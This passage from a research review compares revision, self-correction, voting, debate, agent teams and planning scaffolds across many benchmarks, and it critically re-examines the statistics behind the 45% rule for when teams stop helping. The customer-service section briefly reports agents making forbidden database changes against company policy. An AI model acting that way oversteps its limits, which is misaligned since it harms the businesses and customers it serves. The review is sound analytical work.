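| LiveCodeBench, pair 1 | 50.6% | 61.1% | 87.0% | 83.9% |
| LiveCodeBench, pair 2 | 28.5% | 43.1% | 86.0% | 78.1% |

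In the second row, Gemini 3 Flash did slightly better without the draft than with it, although revision appears to have raised accuracy by 54 points. On the multiple-choice tests, most of the improvement came from a stronger model solving the question from scratch, and the content of the draft made no significant difference.

On code, scores rose by 26 points for GPT-5-mini and 43 for Gemini 3 Flash when the prompt included a stub. Replacing the stub with a weak model's draft lowered them by 3.1 and 7.9 points. Ning and colleagues suggest that a stub prompts the model to write a complete program, whereas a real draft ties it to fragile choices, such as how to read the input. Such large gains from an empty function suggest that many direct answers failed because of their form, not their algorithm. The prompt's wording changed along with the stub, so the stub's own contribution is unknown,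 but one call with the stub still scored higher than two calls with a draft.

In pair 1, the loss from real code grew with problem difficulty, from 0.6 points on easy problems to 3.4 on medium and 5.1 on hard ones. Those figures represent 2, 13 and 18 problems, so the trend fits the explanation but is not strong evidence for it.

Drafts became useful when the models swapped roles, with Gemini 3 Flash writing the drafts and GPT-4o-mini giving the final answers. GPT-4o-mini scored 34.3% on GPQA alone, 30.8% with an empty draft and 57.6% with Gemini's drafts. But the drafts themselves were 89.9% correct, so using them unchanged would have been more accurate. GPT-4o-mini must have given wrong answers to at least 64 of the 178 questions that the drafts had right.

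Drafts helped weak reviewers much more than strong ones on multiple-choice questions. This could be an expertise reversal, or it could be because the weak reviewers received better drafts. Researchers would have to give both groups the same drafts to isolate the effect of the reviewer's strength.

### A model checking its own answer

In intrinsic self-correction, a model reviews its own work without outside information. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that this usually made answers worse. On 200 GSM8K problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review and 89.0% after two. The weaker Llama-2 fell from 62.0% to 43.5% and then 36.5%.

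Some earlier studies had reported gains because their programs consulted the answer key and stopped the review once an answer was right, so the review could never replace a right answer with a wrong one. Under the same rule, GPT-4's score rose to 97.5%. Another reported gain, from 53.0 to 61.1 on a writing task with set constraints, came from a review prompt that explained the task better than the first prompt had. When Huang and colleagues put the full instructions in the first prompt, the model scored 81.8 before the review and 75.1 after it.

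Results for newer models are better. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on several kinds of task. The table shows the results on the multiple-choice part of BBEH, a set of difficult reasoning problems, with repair and damage rates calculated from the paper's counts.

| Model | Bare accuracy | Gain | Repair rate | Damage rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
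| Mistral Large | 27.8% | −1.3 | 12% | 35% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.0% | −0.5 | 20% | 38% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 39.0% | +3.8 | 11% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 42.0% | +5.8 | 27% | 23% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 84.0% | +1.1 | 25% | 3% |

Gemini 3 Pro corrected about the same share of its mistakes as Flash Lite but changed a much smaller share of its right answers to wrong ones. If it had spoiled 23% of them, as Flash Lite did, it would have lost about 15 points. Instead it made a small gain, which could be due to chance.

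Self-correction can help little even when a model makes many mistakes. On HLE, the reasoning model Gemini 2.5 Pro got about two thirds of the questions wrong, yet self-correction repaired only 17 answers out of 161 and spoiled 15. Flash Lite, by contrast, gained 7 points. Stav and colleagues suggest that a strong model may already correct itself while it reasons, which would leave less for a second pass to fix.

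*First Try Matters* (2025) offers some support for this. It found that training reasoning models on solutions with more reflection mainly improved the first answer they reached. Increasing the share of training examples in which reflection fixed a mistake did not make the models better at fixing wrong answers. However, *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1, also a reasoning model, improved consistently when it refined its answers, though with diminishing returns over longer chains of correction.

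Whether self-correction helps depends at least as much on the task as on the model. Stav and colleagues also tested satisfiability problems, in which a model has to make a logical formula true by setting each variable to true or false. Solutions are hard to find but easy to check. Self-correction improved the results of all five models and removed about two thirds of their mistakes on average.

Checking is much harder in materials science. In *MatSciBench* (2025), five models without extended reasoning changed 342 right answers to wrong ones and 233 wrong answers to right ones. In about 70% of the cases where a right answer became wrong, the model had reported an error that didn't exist. The loss was 2.6% on easy questions and 1.1% on hard ones, as one would expect, since the models had more right answers to lose on easy questions.

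A model can also repair a mistake without noticing it. In Li's experiment, Claude 3 Haiku corrected 29% of its wrong solutions but identified only 10% of them as wrong. It may simply have solved those problems again. Stav and colleagues did not compare self-correction with repeated attempts, so some of their gains may also have come from solving the problems again.

### Voting over repeated answers

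The simplest way to use extra calls is to ask the same question several times and take the most common answer, which researchers call self-consistency. Voting makes the model's most likely answer even more likely to be chosen, whether or not it is right. If a question has two possible answers and the model has a 60% chance of being right each time, a vote over five independent answers is right about 68% of the time. If the model's chance is 40%, the vote is right about 32% of the time.

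The gain from voting therefore depends on how a model's errors are spread across problems, as well as on its average accuracy. If a model has a 95% chance of solving each problem on any attempt, a vote of five attempts would raise its accuracy to about 99.9%. Voting would not help a model that always solves the same 95 problems out of 100 and always gives the same wrong answers to the other five.

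*Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) reports that when researchers introduced the method in 2022, a vote over 40 answers raised accuracy on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (Loo, 2025) found much smaller gains with newer models. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 98% on MATH-500 with one answer and 99.6% with 15. With 20 answers, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gained 0.4 points on HotpotQA, which tests reasoning across several documents.

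The gain from voting has clearly shrunk in percentage points, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's failures still fell from 2% to 0.4%, a reduction of four fifths, compared with about two fifths from voting in 2022. Loo tested Flash-Lite on only 250 questions, so its 0.4-point gain came from a single question. Loo interprets a slight drop in Flash-Lite's maths score with more than 15 answers as evidence that voting can hurt capable models, but the sample is too small to support this. Loo also had another model pick the most consistent answer instead of counting votes, so some of the errors may have come from that step.

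Comparing one model at different stages of training would give better evidence that the benefit fades. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) cites such a result by Costello and colleagues, who found that voting helped less as further training improved a model's single answers.

Voting can fail with weak models too. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested two small models on GPQA Diamond and found that voting hurt one on 56.6% of the questions and the other on 65.7%. Even when the answers strongly agreed, they were not reliably right.

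*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) tested four models as agents, including GPT-5 and a Claude model, and found that voting across three runs gained only 0 to 2 points. Agreement between runs was more useful for deciding when to trust an answer. On tasks where all three runs agreed, three of the four models were right 87% to 88% of the time. Those tasks made up only 54% to 62% of the total, so a user would need another way to handle the rest.

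### Debate compared with a vote

The agents in a debate answer independently before they read each other's answers. Comparing a vote over these first answers with a vote over their final answers shows what the discussion adds.

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared voting with debate among five agents, using Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on seven tests. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's averages of the results were 0.670 for a single run, 0.747 for a vote over the five first answers, and 0.715 for a two-round debate. The vote gained about 7.6 points over a single run, and debating the answers lost 3.1 of them. On arithmetic, Qwen scored 99% with the vote, 76% after a two-round debate and 67% after three rounds.

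Choi and colleagues explain this with a theory in which each agent treats every answer it reads as one more vote. If each agent has a 60% chance of being right, on average 60% of the answers it reads are right, so counting them leaves the average at 60%. Some groups move towards the right answer and others away from it, but these shifts cancel out. In their experiments, the agents' average accuracy stayed roughly flat, as the theory predicts. The theory leaves out the quality of the arguments, so it may not hold for models that can recognise a better argument.

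Debate can make the final vote worse even when the agents' average accuracy stays flat, because agents that copy each other make the same mistakes. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi compared a debate among five copies of Llama-3.1-8B with five independent answers on 250 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. After the debate, all five agents agreed on a wrong answer for 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% for the independent answers.

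Choi and colleagues repeated part of their experiment with the larger Qwen2.5-32B. On GSM8K, the vote scored 94.3% and the two-round debate 94.0%, so discussion was no more useful to the larger model. A single run scored only 75.7%, compared with 87.1% for the 7-billion-parameter model. That low score is surprising on easy maths and may be due to a formatting problem, so the apparent 19-point gain from voting is weak evidence of how voting's benefit changes with capability.

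### PACE's audit and equal computing

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's *PACE* audited nine published studies of communicating agents, five of which compared the agents with both a single answer and repeated sampling. In those five studies, the agents beat the single answer in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these they did no better than repeated sampling. Their gain over the single answer clearly exceeded random variation in only 15 of the 53, so many of these gains may have been due to chance.

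Across 474 comparisons with repeated sampling or a matched budget, the agents scored 4.2 points lower on average, and they scored the same or lower in 74% of cases. The sampling baseline often used less computing than the agents, so their losses to it are stronger evidence against them.

The audit doesn't show how often communication helps in general, because six of its nine studies were themselves sceptical audits and one study supplied 180 of the 516 agent configurations.

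Debate still shows little advantage in studies that match the amount of computation more closely. Huang and colleagues found that a debate using nine responses from GPT-3.5 solved 83.0% of GSM8K problems, while a vote over nine responses solved 88.2%. In the audited study that matched the number of reasoning tokens, teams trailed a single agent by only 0.7 points on average. In another study, which used roughly equal computation, debate beat voting by 1.3 points, and having a model combine several answers beat voting by 2.7.

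In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's own experiment on MMLU-Pro, debate scored 56.7%, compared with 40.8% for a single answer. Repeated sampling with the same number of tokens would have scored an estimated 58.1%, but its difference from debate is small enough to be due to chance. When the agents received messages from unrelated questions instead of each other's answers, they still scored 55.0%. The content of the discussion therefore contributed little of debate's 16-point gain over a single answer.

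The audit shows no sign that debate gets worse as models improve. Agents scored 2.8 points below the sampled or matched baselines with reasoning models and 5.3 points below with ordinary ones. But the comparisons came from different studies and tasks, so they can't show that reasoning training reduced the gap. The agents also usually worked on the same question, and teams that divide a task into parts may behave differently.

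### Feedback that is better than the model's judgement

Whether a second pass helps or hurts depends more on how good the feedback is relative to the model's own answers than on the model's strength alone. GPT-4o-mini benefited from Gemini 3 Flash's drafts because they were much better than its own answers, while GPT-4o-mini's drafts did not help Gemini. A reviewer that helps one model may therefore mislead a stronger one.

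Choi and colleagues tested the extreme case of good feedback by using the answer key to lock an agent's answer as soon as it was right. This raised the average accuracy of a five-round debate among Qwen agents from 70.8% to 82.9%, well above that of a vote. Nobody has an answer key in practice, but the result shows how much debate could gain if agents stopped abandoning right answers.

Some practical checks supply reliable information that a model can't get by rereading its work. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), models used a tool to check the web links in their answers and replaced dead ones. In the final answers, 0.6% of links were dead with GPT-5.1, compared with 7.5% in preliminary tests with the smaller GPT-5-nano. GPT-5-nano called the tool but kept proposing addresses that the tool had flagged, and 48 invented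 addresses remained after as many as 14 rounds of correction. Stronger models may benefit more from this kind of feedback because they are better at acting on it.

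## Dividing a task among several agents

Agents in a debate all work on the same question, but developers also build teams in which each agent takes a different part of a task. One might read a company's filings while another searches the news. A team can cover more material this way, but someone has to split up the task, tell each agent what it needs to know and combine the results. These steps can go wrong, and a single agent doesn't need any of them.

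In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, the most systematic comparison of such teams with single agents, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) concluded that coordination stops being worthwhile once a single agent solves more than about 45% of the tasks. If that held generally, the benefit would reverse at a known level of ability, and developers could use that level to decide when to switch to a single agent.

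### Four designs and what they cost

Kim and colleagues compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In an *independent* team, three agents work separately and their outputs are joined without checking or voting. In a *centralized* team, an *orchestrator* agent plans the work, assigns it to three other agents and collects their findings, for up to five rounds. In a *decentralized* team, three agents with no leader message each other over three rounds and settle on an answer, much as in a debate, but they also use tools between messages. A *hybrid* team has an orchestrator and also lets the other agents message each other.

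Communication between agents uses up the token budget. A single agent took an average of 7.2 turns on a task, an independent team 11.4, a decentralized team 26.1, a centralized team 27.7 and a hybrid team 44.3. The reported average budget was the same for every design, about 4,800 tokens of reasoning per attempt, which leaves roughly 670 tokens per turn for the single agent and 170 for the centralized team.

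Information can also get lost between agents. A single agent can look back at everything it has done, while a member of a team knows only what the others put in their messages. But Kim and colleagues found that centralized teams failed to use something already established in only 8.3% of cases, compared with 15.8% to 25.2% for the baseline, perhaps because the orchestrator pulled the findings together. In hybrid teams, agents misread messages or disagreed over who does what in 12.4% of cases.

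Finally, one agent can build on another's mistake. The study's best-known figures are that independent teams "amplify" errors 17.2 times and centralized teams 4.4 times. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures cause, based on the records of a run. They can't be ratios of failure rates, because a single agent already fails on about half the tasks. Teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as a single agent.

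Coordination problems matter more when a single agent rarely fails. Suppose each hand-off between agents has a 5% chance of losing an essential detail. Three hand-offs would then make the team fail about 14% of the tasks that a single agent would have solved. If dividing the work also lets the team solve 20% of the tasks that the single agent would have failed, it helps as long as the single agent's accuracy is below about 58%. If the team solves only 5% of those tasks, the threshold drops to about 26%. These rates may differ between kinds of task.

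### Finance and Minecraft

The experiments tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks. Anthropic retired one model before the last two benchmarks were run, which left 260 combinations of model, design and benchmark. The table shows average success rates on the first four benchmarks. Finance Agent has questions for a junior financial analyst, WorkBench has office tasks such as managing email and calendars, BrowseComp-Plus requires facts from several web pages, and PlanCraft involves making objects in Minecraft.

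| Benchmark | Single agent | Centralized team | Decentralized team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | 34.9% | 63.1% | 60.9% |
| WorkBench | 62.9% | 62.1% | 66.4% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 31.8% | 31.9% | 34.7% |
| PlanCraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | 33.2% |

Kim and colleagues give these effects as percentages of the single agent's score. The largest gain, 80.8% for centralized teams on Finance Agent, is 28 percentage points. The largest loss, 70.0% for independent teams on PlanCraft, is about 40 points, as success fell from 56.8% to 17.0%.

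The records of the runs suggest that the two tasks came out so differently because one divides up much better than the other. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, put six blocks on the crafting grid and crafted the wall. A centralized team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, but the lookup was instant and every agent could see the inventory, so only the third agent did anything necessary. For a question about a merger, one agent can read the regulatory news, another can read the official filings and a third can look at the effect on operations. A single agent working through them in turn tended not to search widely enough.

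The single agent's accuracy alone can't explain this pattern. Single agents did about equally badly on Finance Agent and BrowseComp-Plus, but a centralized team gained 28 points on Finance Agent and nothing on BrowseComp-Plus. Single agents scored above 45% on both WorkBench and PlanCraft, yet a centralized team lost less than a point on WorkBench and nearly 29 on PlanCraft.

The repair and damage rates can't be the same across these tasks either. On Finance Agent, the centralized team must have repaired at least 43% of the single agent's failures, averaged over the models. On PlanCraft, it must have turned at least half of the single agent's successes into failures. The records suggest that it repaired almost none of the failures there. If so, a team would do worse than the single agent on PlanCraft, however accurate the single agent was.

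### Where the 45% comes from

The threshold comes from a regression, an equation fitted to predict how well each system performs. Its inputs include the model's general capability, the number of tools, the number of agents, the single agent's score on the benchmark and several measures of coordination. All are standardized, meaning that zero is the average and one unit is a standard deviation. If *n* is the number of agents (on a logarithmic scale) and *s* is the single agent's score, the terms that matter here are

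0.040*n* + 0.250*s* − 0.236*ns*

The last term is an *interaction*, which lets the effect of adding agents depend on how good the single agent is. Increasing *n* by one unit changes the prediction by 0.040 − 0.236*s*. The change is positive when *s* is low and reaches zero at *s* = 0.040/0.236, or about 0.17, which Kim and colleagues convert to a success rate of about 45%.

The crossing point is therefore 0.17 standard deviations above the average single-agent score, which was about 45%, going by the results for each benchmark. It is so close to the average because the coefficient for the number of agents is close to zero. That coefficient is also very uncertain (*p* = 0.487), with a 95% interval from about −0.07 to 0.15. Even if the interaction were known exactly, the crossing point could lie anywhere from 0.3 standard deviations below the average to 0.65 above it. With a standard deviation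 of 20 points, that would be about 39% to 58%.

A second problem with this calculation is that it changes the number of agents while holding everything else in the equation fixed, including the overhead and efficiency of coordination. A developer who adds agents will change those too. So even according to the equation, 45% isn't the point at which the total effect of using a team is zero.

The whole equation explains 46% of the variation in the results it was fitted to (*R*² = 0.463) and 37% in results held back for testing (*R*² = 0.373). On the benchmarks it was fitted to, it correctly predicted the best design 87% of the time. It was less accurate for three newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash. It predicted that a hybrid team would be best for all three on BrowseComp-Plus, but a centralized or decentralized team beat the hybrid for each model.

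### Does the interaction hold up?

A rule about when teams stop helping depends on the interaction term, and the sources appear to disagree about whether that term is statistically sound. In the preprint, the saturation effect remains significant under a stricter test (*p* = 0.004). Yang and Shi write that the interaction is not significant under that test.

The stricter test is necessary because the 260 results come from only six benchmarks, so they are not all independent. If PlanCraft is a bad task for teams, that will affect all 45 results on it. *Cluster-robust* tests allow for this by treating results on the same benchmark as related.

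Yang and Shi are right. In the preprint's own table of these tests, the interaction has a cluster-robust *p* of 0.105, which is not significant. The 0.004 is the *p*-value for the single agent's score as a separate term, the 0.250*s* in the formula. That term shows that both teams and single agents do better where a single agent does well, which doesn't show whether the team helped. The two results are easy to confuse because 0.004 is also the interaction's *p*-value before any correction. When the researchers corrected instead for testing 19 coefficients at once, it rose to 0.084.

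One related result did remain significant under the cluster-robust test. Designs that scored higher on error amplification did worse where the single agent was strong (*p* = 0.030). This fits the idea that strong models lose more from coordination, but the result was not significant after correcting for the number of coefficients tested.

The estimated interaction has also shrunk as the data grew. An earlier analysis of 180 combinations on four benchmarks put it at −0.404 and explained 52% of the variation in held-out results. Adding SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench weakened the interaction to −0.236 and reduced the explained variation to 37%. The preprint describes the equation as "the first universal equation for agentic systems". The study later appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* as *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026). Yang and Shi, who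 cite that version, describe the threshold as a practical rule for choosing a design. Kim and colleagues do not present it as a universal law.

### The same team with weaker and stronger models

The two added benchmarks are more informative about reversal than the regression is, because they show the same kind of team on the same tasks with models of different strength. SWE-bench Verified consists of real software problems to fix, and Terminal-Bench consists of jobs done through a command line. Each table entry lists the success rate of a single agent, then that of a centralized team.

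| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 5% → 35% | 25% → 20% |
| GPT-5 mini | 40% → 50% | 30% → 15% |
| GPT-5 | 65% → 60% | 30% → 45% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 15% → 25% | 15% → 15% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% → 35% | 20% → 25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% → 55% | 45% → 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70% → 50% | 25% → 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75% → 70% | 60% → 45% |

On SWE-bench Verified, the team helped all three models below 45% and hurt all five above it. This pattern is consistent with a reversal, but each figure comes from only 20 tasks and is uncertain by about 20 points either way. GPT-5 nano's rise from one success to seven is fairly convincing, but GPT-5 solved only one fewer task. On Terminal-Bench, the OpenAI models show the opposite trend, as the two weaker ones did worse with the team and GPT-5 gained 15 points.

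Kim and colleagues report that the 45% rule predicted the direction of the effect in 15 of these 16 cases, but they counted only the best of the four team designs each time. The best of four noisy scores is probably a lucky one, which gives the teams an unfair advantage, particularly against a single agent with a low score. For centralized teams alone, the table shows 12 correct predictions, two ties and two misses. Luck in the single agent's score also helps the rule, for the reason given earlier.

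The three newer models show that a more capable model can still benefit. All three have the same score on a broad index of capability, higher than any model in the original set. On BrowseComp-Plus, GPT-5.2 went from 45% alone to 48% with its best team, Gemini 3.0 Pro from 36% to 50%, and Gemini 3.0 Flash from 34% to 48%. These are also best-of-four figures, so the 3-point gain means little, but the 14-point gains are harder to dismiss. If there is a threshold, it depends on how well the model does the particular task, not on its overall capability.

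Replacing some members with weaker models didn't avoid the problem. Centralized teams that mixed strong and weak models scored an average of 12.6 points below teams made up entirely of the stronger model. In all three model families, weak orchestrators with strong workers scored only 2 to 5 points higher than strong orchestrators with weak workers.

### Teams that serve customers

In all six benchmarks, the agent gets its task and then works alone. Yang and Shi tested the rule on customer service, where the agent has to get information from the customer as it goes along. They used τ²-bench, in which another model plays the customer of an airline, a shop or a telecom company. The agent must follow the company's policy, and it succeeds if the database or the customer's device ends up in the right state.

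In their centralized team of agents, an orchestrator talked to the customer and planned, a second agent read and changed the database, and a third advised on policy. They compared this team with the benchmark's standard single agent, using six small or mid-sized models from OpenAI, Google and the Qwen family. Each system attempted 50 tasks in each area, three times per task. The study included about 7,950 conversations, counting follow-up tests.

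Teams could use up to four times as many tokens as the single agent used in a fairly long conversation (its 75th percentile). The conversation ended when a team ran out of tokens. The single agents had no limit, though none of them would have reached the teams' limit in the trial runs.

The table gives the single agent's success rate for the OpenAI and Google models, with the gain from the team in brackets.

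| Model | Airline | Shop | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 42.7% (+2.7) | 68.0% (−23.3) | 32.7% (−13.3) |
| GPT-5 mini | 74.7% (−16.7) | 76.0% (−28.0) | 77.3% (−11.3) |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 78.7% (−16.0) | 77.3% (−36.0) | 34.0% (−22.0) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.7% (−25.3) | 80.0% (−54.7) | 91.3% (−80.7) |

The weighted average across these 12 combinations is a loss of 28 points (95% interval: 12 to 44). The only positive figure could easily be due to chance. A Qwen model also passed the checks for technical faults on the telecom tasks, and its team lost 71 points.

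The rule predicts that the team will lose when the single agent scores above 45%, and the team did lose in all ten cases clearly above that threshold. But always predicting a win for the single agent would have been right in those cases too. Only two cases were clearly below 45%, both on telecom tasks, and the rule was wrong about both, because the team lost by 13 and 22 points. Those two models scored much better in the other areas, so their low telecom scores seem to reflect hard tasks more than weak models.

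The study doesn't establish whether the gain from using a team declines with capability. In five of the six comparisons between a weaker and a stronger model from the same company, the stronger model lost more from the team. With capability measured in the other two areas, as described earlier, the slope was −0.41, so a model that scores 10 points higher elsewhere would lose about 4 points more by using a team. But the 95% interval runs from −1.51 to +0.68, which means the loss could be anywhere from 15 points more to 7 points less. The results varied far more between combinations of model and area than sampling error would explain, and 12 combinations were too few to average out that variation.

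### Running out of budget

About three quarters of the average loss came from conversations in which the team ran out of tokens. Gemini 3 Flash's team ran out in 68% of telecom conversations and succeeded in none of those. In all six comparisons between models from the same company, the stronger model's team ran out more often than the weaker one's. The way the token limit worked may therefore explain part of the apparent trend with capability.

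Yang and Shi removed the limit in the three cases where the single agent scored below or near 45%. In one telecom case, the team then matched the single agent but used 5.5 times as many tokens. In the other, the team still lost by 10 points, and the airline case remained a tie. Yang and Shi didn't remove the limit for the strong models, which had the largest losses under it, so we don't know how much of an 80-point loss would remain if the team could finish its work.

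Teams with a policy adviser did not make clearly fewer forbidden changes to the database than single agents did. The single agents made a wrong change in 55 of 1,950 conversations and the teams in 43, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The teams did nothing more often than the single agents when they should have changed something.

The results also depended on which model simulated the customer. On the airline tasks, GPT-5 nano's scores with and without a team were tied when GPT-5.2 played the customer, but the team scored 10 points higher when GPT-4.1 did. This was the only clear benefit from a team in the study. Changing the customer model made little difference for two Gemini models.

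### A planner that couldn't see the tools

The team also had a serious design flaw. Only the database agent could see the tool definitions, which list each tool's name and the inputs it needs, so the orchestrator had to order changes without them. The study plan required the database agent to carry out at least 90% of these orders exactly as written, but it did so for only 25%. It corrected another 13% that named a tool that didn't exist and 19% that used the wrong names for a tool's inputs, and it refused or sent back 41%.

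The plan also called for fixing such a fault and running the experiment again. Yang and Shi built a fix that showed the orchestrator the definitions, and in a small trial the share of orders carried out as written rose to 72% (13 of 18). They did not repeat the main experiment, which they report as a departure from their plan. The 28-point loss is therefore evidence about this team of agents, and a team with a better-informed orchestrator might lose less.

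Yang and Shi also gave a single agent the same limit as the team and made it plan each step and review the plan before acting. On the telecom tasks, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite scored 36.0% this way, compared with 34.0% for the ordinary single agent and 12.0% for the team. The planning agent used almost as many tokens as the team. Gemini's team must therefore have been hurt by dividing the work or by hiding the tool definitions from the planner, not by planning and reviewing. The experiment can't separate those two causes because the single agent could see the definitions. GPT-5 nano's team also scored 8 points lower than its planning agent on telecom tasks, and tied with it on airline tasks.

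I think the two studies are compatible. Yang and Shi point out that a customer reveals information bit by bit, so nobody can divide up the task in advance. Kim and colleagues found the largest gains on financial questions, which are easy to divide.

 The difference between the tasks may matter more than the difference in accuracy.

### Other evidence on stronger models

Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems? Why Not Both?*, reached a conclusion close to the 45% rule. As Kim and colleagues summarise it, the benefits of teams shrink as models improve, and the strongest models often outperform teams. This is evidence that the benefits fade and sometimes become losses, but the study reported costs without holding them equal. Tran and Kiela (2026) did hold the amount of reasoning equal and, according to Yang and Shi, found that a single agent was best or tied for best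 at every budget except the smallest.

Very weak models may not benefit either. Yang and Shi cite *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which reports that small models below a minimum level of capability fail to work together. The gain from using a team could then rise with capability before it falls, as the gain from step-by-step prompts did, and a straight line fitted to the results would not show this.

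Working together is also a separate skill, and more capable models aren't necessarily better at it. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* tested eight models that were instructed to help their teammates and lost nothing by doing so. Capability did not predict how well they cooperated. In Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork*, the computer scientist Diyi Yang reports that the best coding agents lose nearly half their capability when two of them share the work, and blames poor coordination rather than poor coding. If that is right, training models to work in teams could shrink the losses, even as the models get better at working alone.

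Some results favour collaboration. *MoCo* (2026), a toolkit for comparing ways of combining models, found that most strategies beat a model working alone in 61.0% of combinations of model and dataset, the best by up to 25.8%. This average covers many kinds of collaboration on 25 datasets, so it doesn't directly test dividing up a task. Companies have also reported large gains from teams of agents, though Yang and Shi note that these teams use many times the tokens of a single agent. For a research question that splits into separate searches, the extra tokens may be worth paying for, even with a strong model.

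## Planning loops, tools and procedures for agents

An agent that works alone also has a scaffold. If the agent has to count a museum's paintings from before 1800, its scaffold may give it a web search and a place to run code, and may also make the model write a plan, follow it and check the result. Even a very capable model needs the search to read this week's catalogue, but it may well plan and check its work without being told to.

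An agent scaffold supplies two kinds of help. *Access* covers what a model can't produce by itself, such as tools, files, feedback from running a program, and notes from earlier sessions. *Procedure* covers ways of working that the model might come up with alone, such as plans, roles and checklists. *ReCreate* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides agent scaffolds into four parts. Tools and memory are mostly access, while the role and the process are mostly procedure.

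A model may not follow a good procedure even when it is able to. Hao and colleagues found that data analysis agents often tested a statistical model on the same data they had fitted it to. The underlying language model could set data aside for a fair test, but didn't do so reliably without a rule. On SWE-bench, agents often saved their changes in a way that left the submitted patch empty, and adding a check before submission raised the success rate by more than 2%. A better model might set data aside and check its patch unprompted, so this kind of help will probably be the first to become less useful.

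### Three scaffolds on GAIA

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* tested whether stronger models depend less on their scaffold. The experiment used three Claude models, Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 (from least to most capable), and also Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. Each model attempted 53 easier questions and 86 harder ones three times with each of three scaffolds.

In ReAct, the simplest scaffold, the model reasons, calls a tool, reads the result and repeats this until it has an answer. In Planner-Actor-Rater, the same model plans without tools, acts on the plan, then judges the answer and either accepts it or asks for another round. In planner-then-executor, the model writes a single plan without tools, then carries it out in response to a fresh prompt. The accuracy figures in the table exclude runs that ended because of a software fault.

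| Model | Questions | ReAct | Planner-Actor-Rater | Planner-then-executor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | Easier | 45.9% | 48.3% | 23.4% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Easier | 66.0% | 78.9% | 79.5% |
| Opus 4.7 | Easier | 83.0% | 80.7% | 83.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Easier | 78.6% | 83.0% | 84.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | Easier | 81.1% | 84.3% | 84.9% |
| Haiku 4.5 | Harder | 31.4% | 50.7% | 24.5% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Harder | 52.3% | 74.4% | 71.0% |
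| Opus 4.7 | Harder | 55.8% | 83.7% | 82.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Harder | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | Harder | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% |

The registered prediction was that the most capable models would have the smallest gap between their scores with the best and worst scaffolds. On the easier questions, the gap was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus, as predicted. On the harder ones, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, so Opus depended on its scaffold at least as much as Haiku did. Opus scored above 80% on the easier questions with every scaffold, which left less room for the scaffolds to differ.

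GPT-5.5's best and worst scaffolds differed by only 4 and 6 points. Chance alone will produce some gap between the best and worst of three scores, even if the scaffolds are equally good. None of the differences between GPT-5.5's scaffolds is statistically significant.

The size of the gap for Opus is uncertain because many runs ended early when Anthropic's service began returning an error code that the testing software couldn't read. On the harder questions, Opus lost 43 of its 258 runs with Planner-Actor-Rater and 53 with planner-then-executor, but none with ReAct. If those runs count as failures, its gap falls from 28 points to 14. Leaving them out amounts to assuming they would have succeeded as often as the rest. But the error tended to occur after the software had trimmed earlier web pages from a long conversation, and long conversations are probably more common on hard questions. The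 true gap is therefore probably between the two figures.

### Different tools or different procedures?

The ReAct scaffold also gave the model a web browser, while the other two gave it a search tool and a text editor. Any difference in results between ReAct and the others could therefore come from the tools, the procedure or both. Planner-Actor-Rater and planner-then-executor had identical tools, so a difference between them must come from procedure.

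On the harder questions, Haiku scored 26 points higher with Planner-Actor-Rater than with planner-then-executor. The difference was less than 4 points for Sonnet and less than 2 for Opus, and neither is distinguishable from chance. On the easier questions, the difference was 25 points for Haiku and no more than 3 for any other model. So with the same tools, the choice of procedure mattered far more to Haiku, the weakest Claude model, than to the other two, which is much closer to the original prediction. Opus's gap is large only in the comparison with ReAct. Opus gained almost as much from planner-then-executor, which has no reviewer and no second round, as from Planner-Actor-Rater. The search tool may account for most of that gain, although both scaffolds also made Opus write a plan.

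Differences in the search tool might also explain why Planner-Actor-Rater helped all three Claude models on the harder questions but made no clear difference to Gemini or GPT-5.5. The tool used each company's own search service if it had one, so the models did not all get the same replacement for the browser.

The choice of procedure mattered for Gemini even though it is a strong model. On the harder questions, it scored 11 points higher with planner-then-executor than with Planner-Actor-Rater, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Extra rounds of review may have led it to abandon right answers, as they did for some models in the self-correction experiments, but the study didn't test this.

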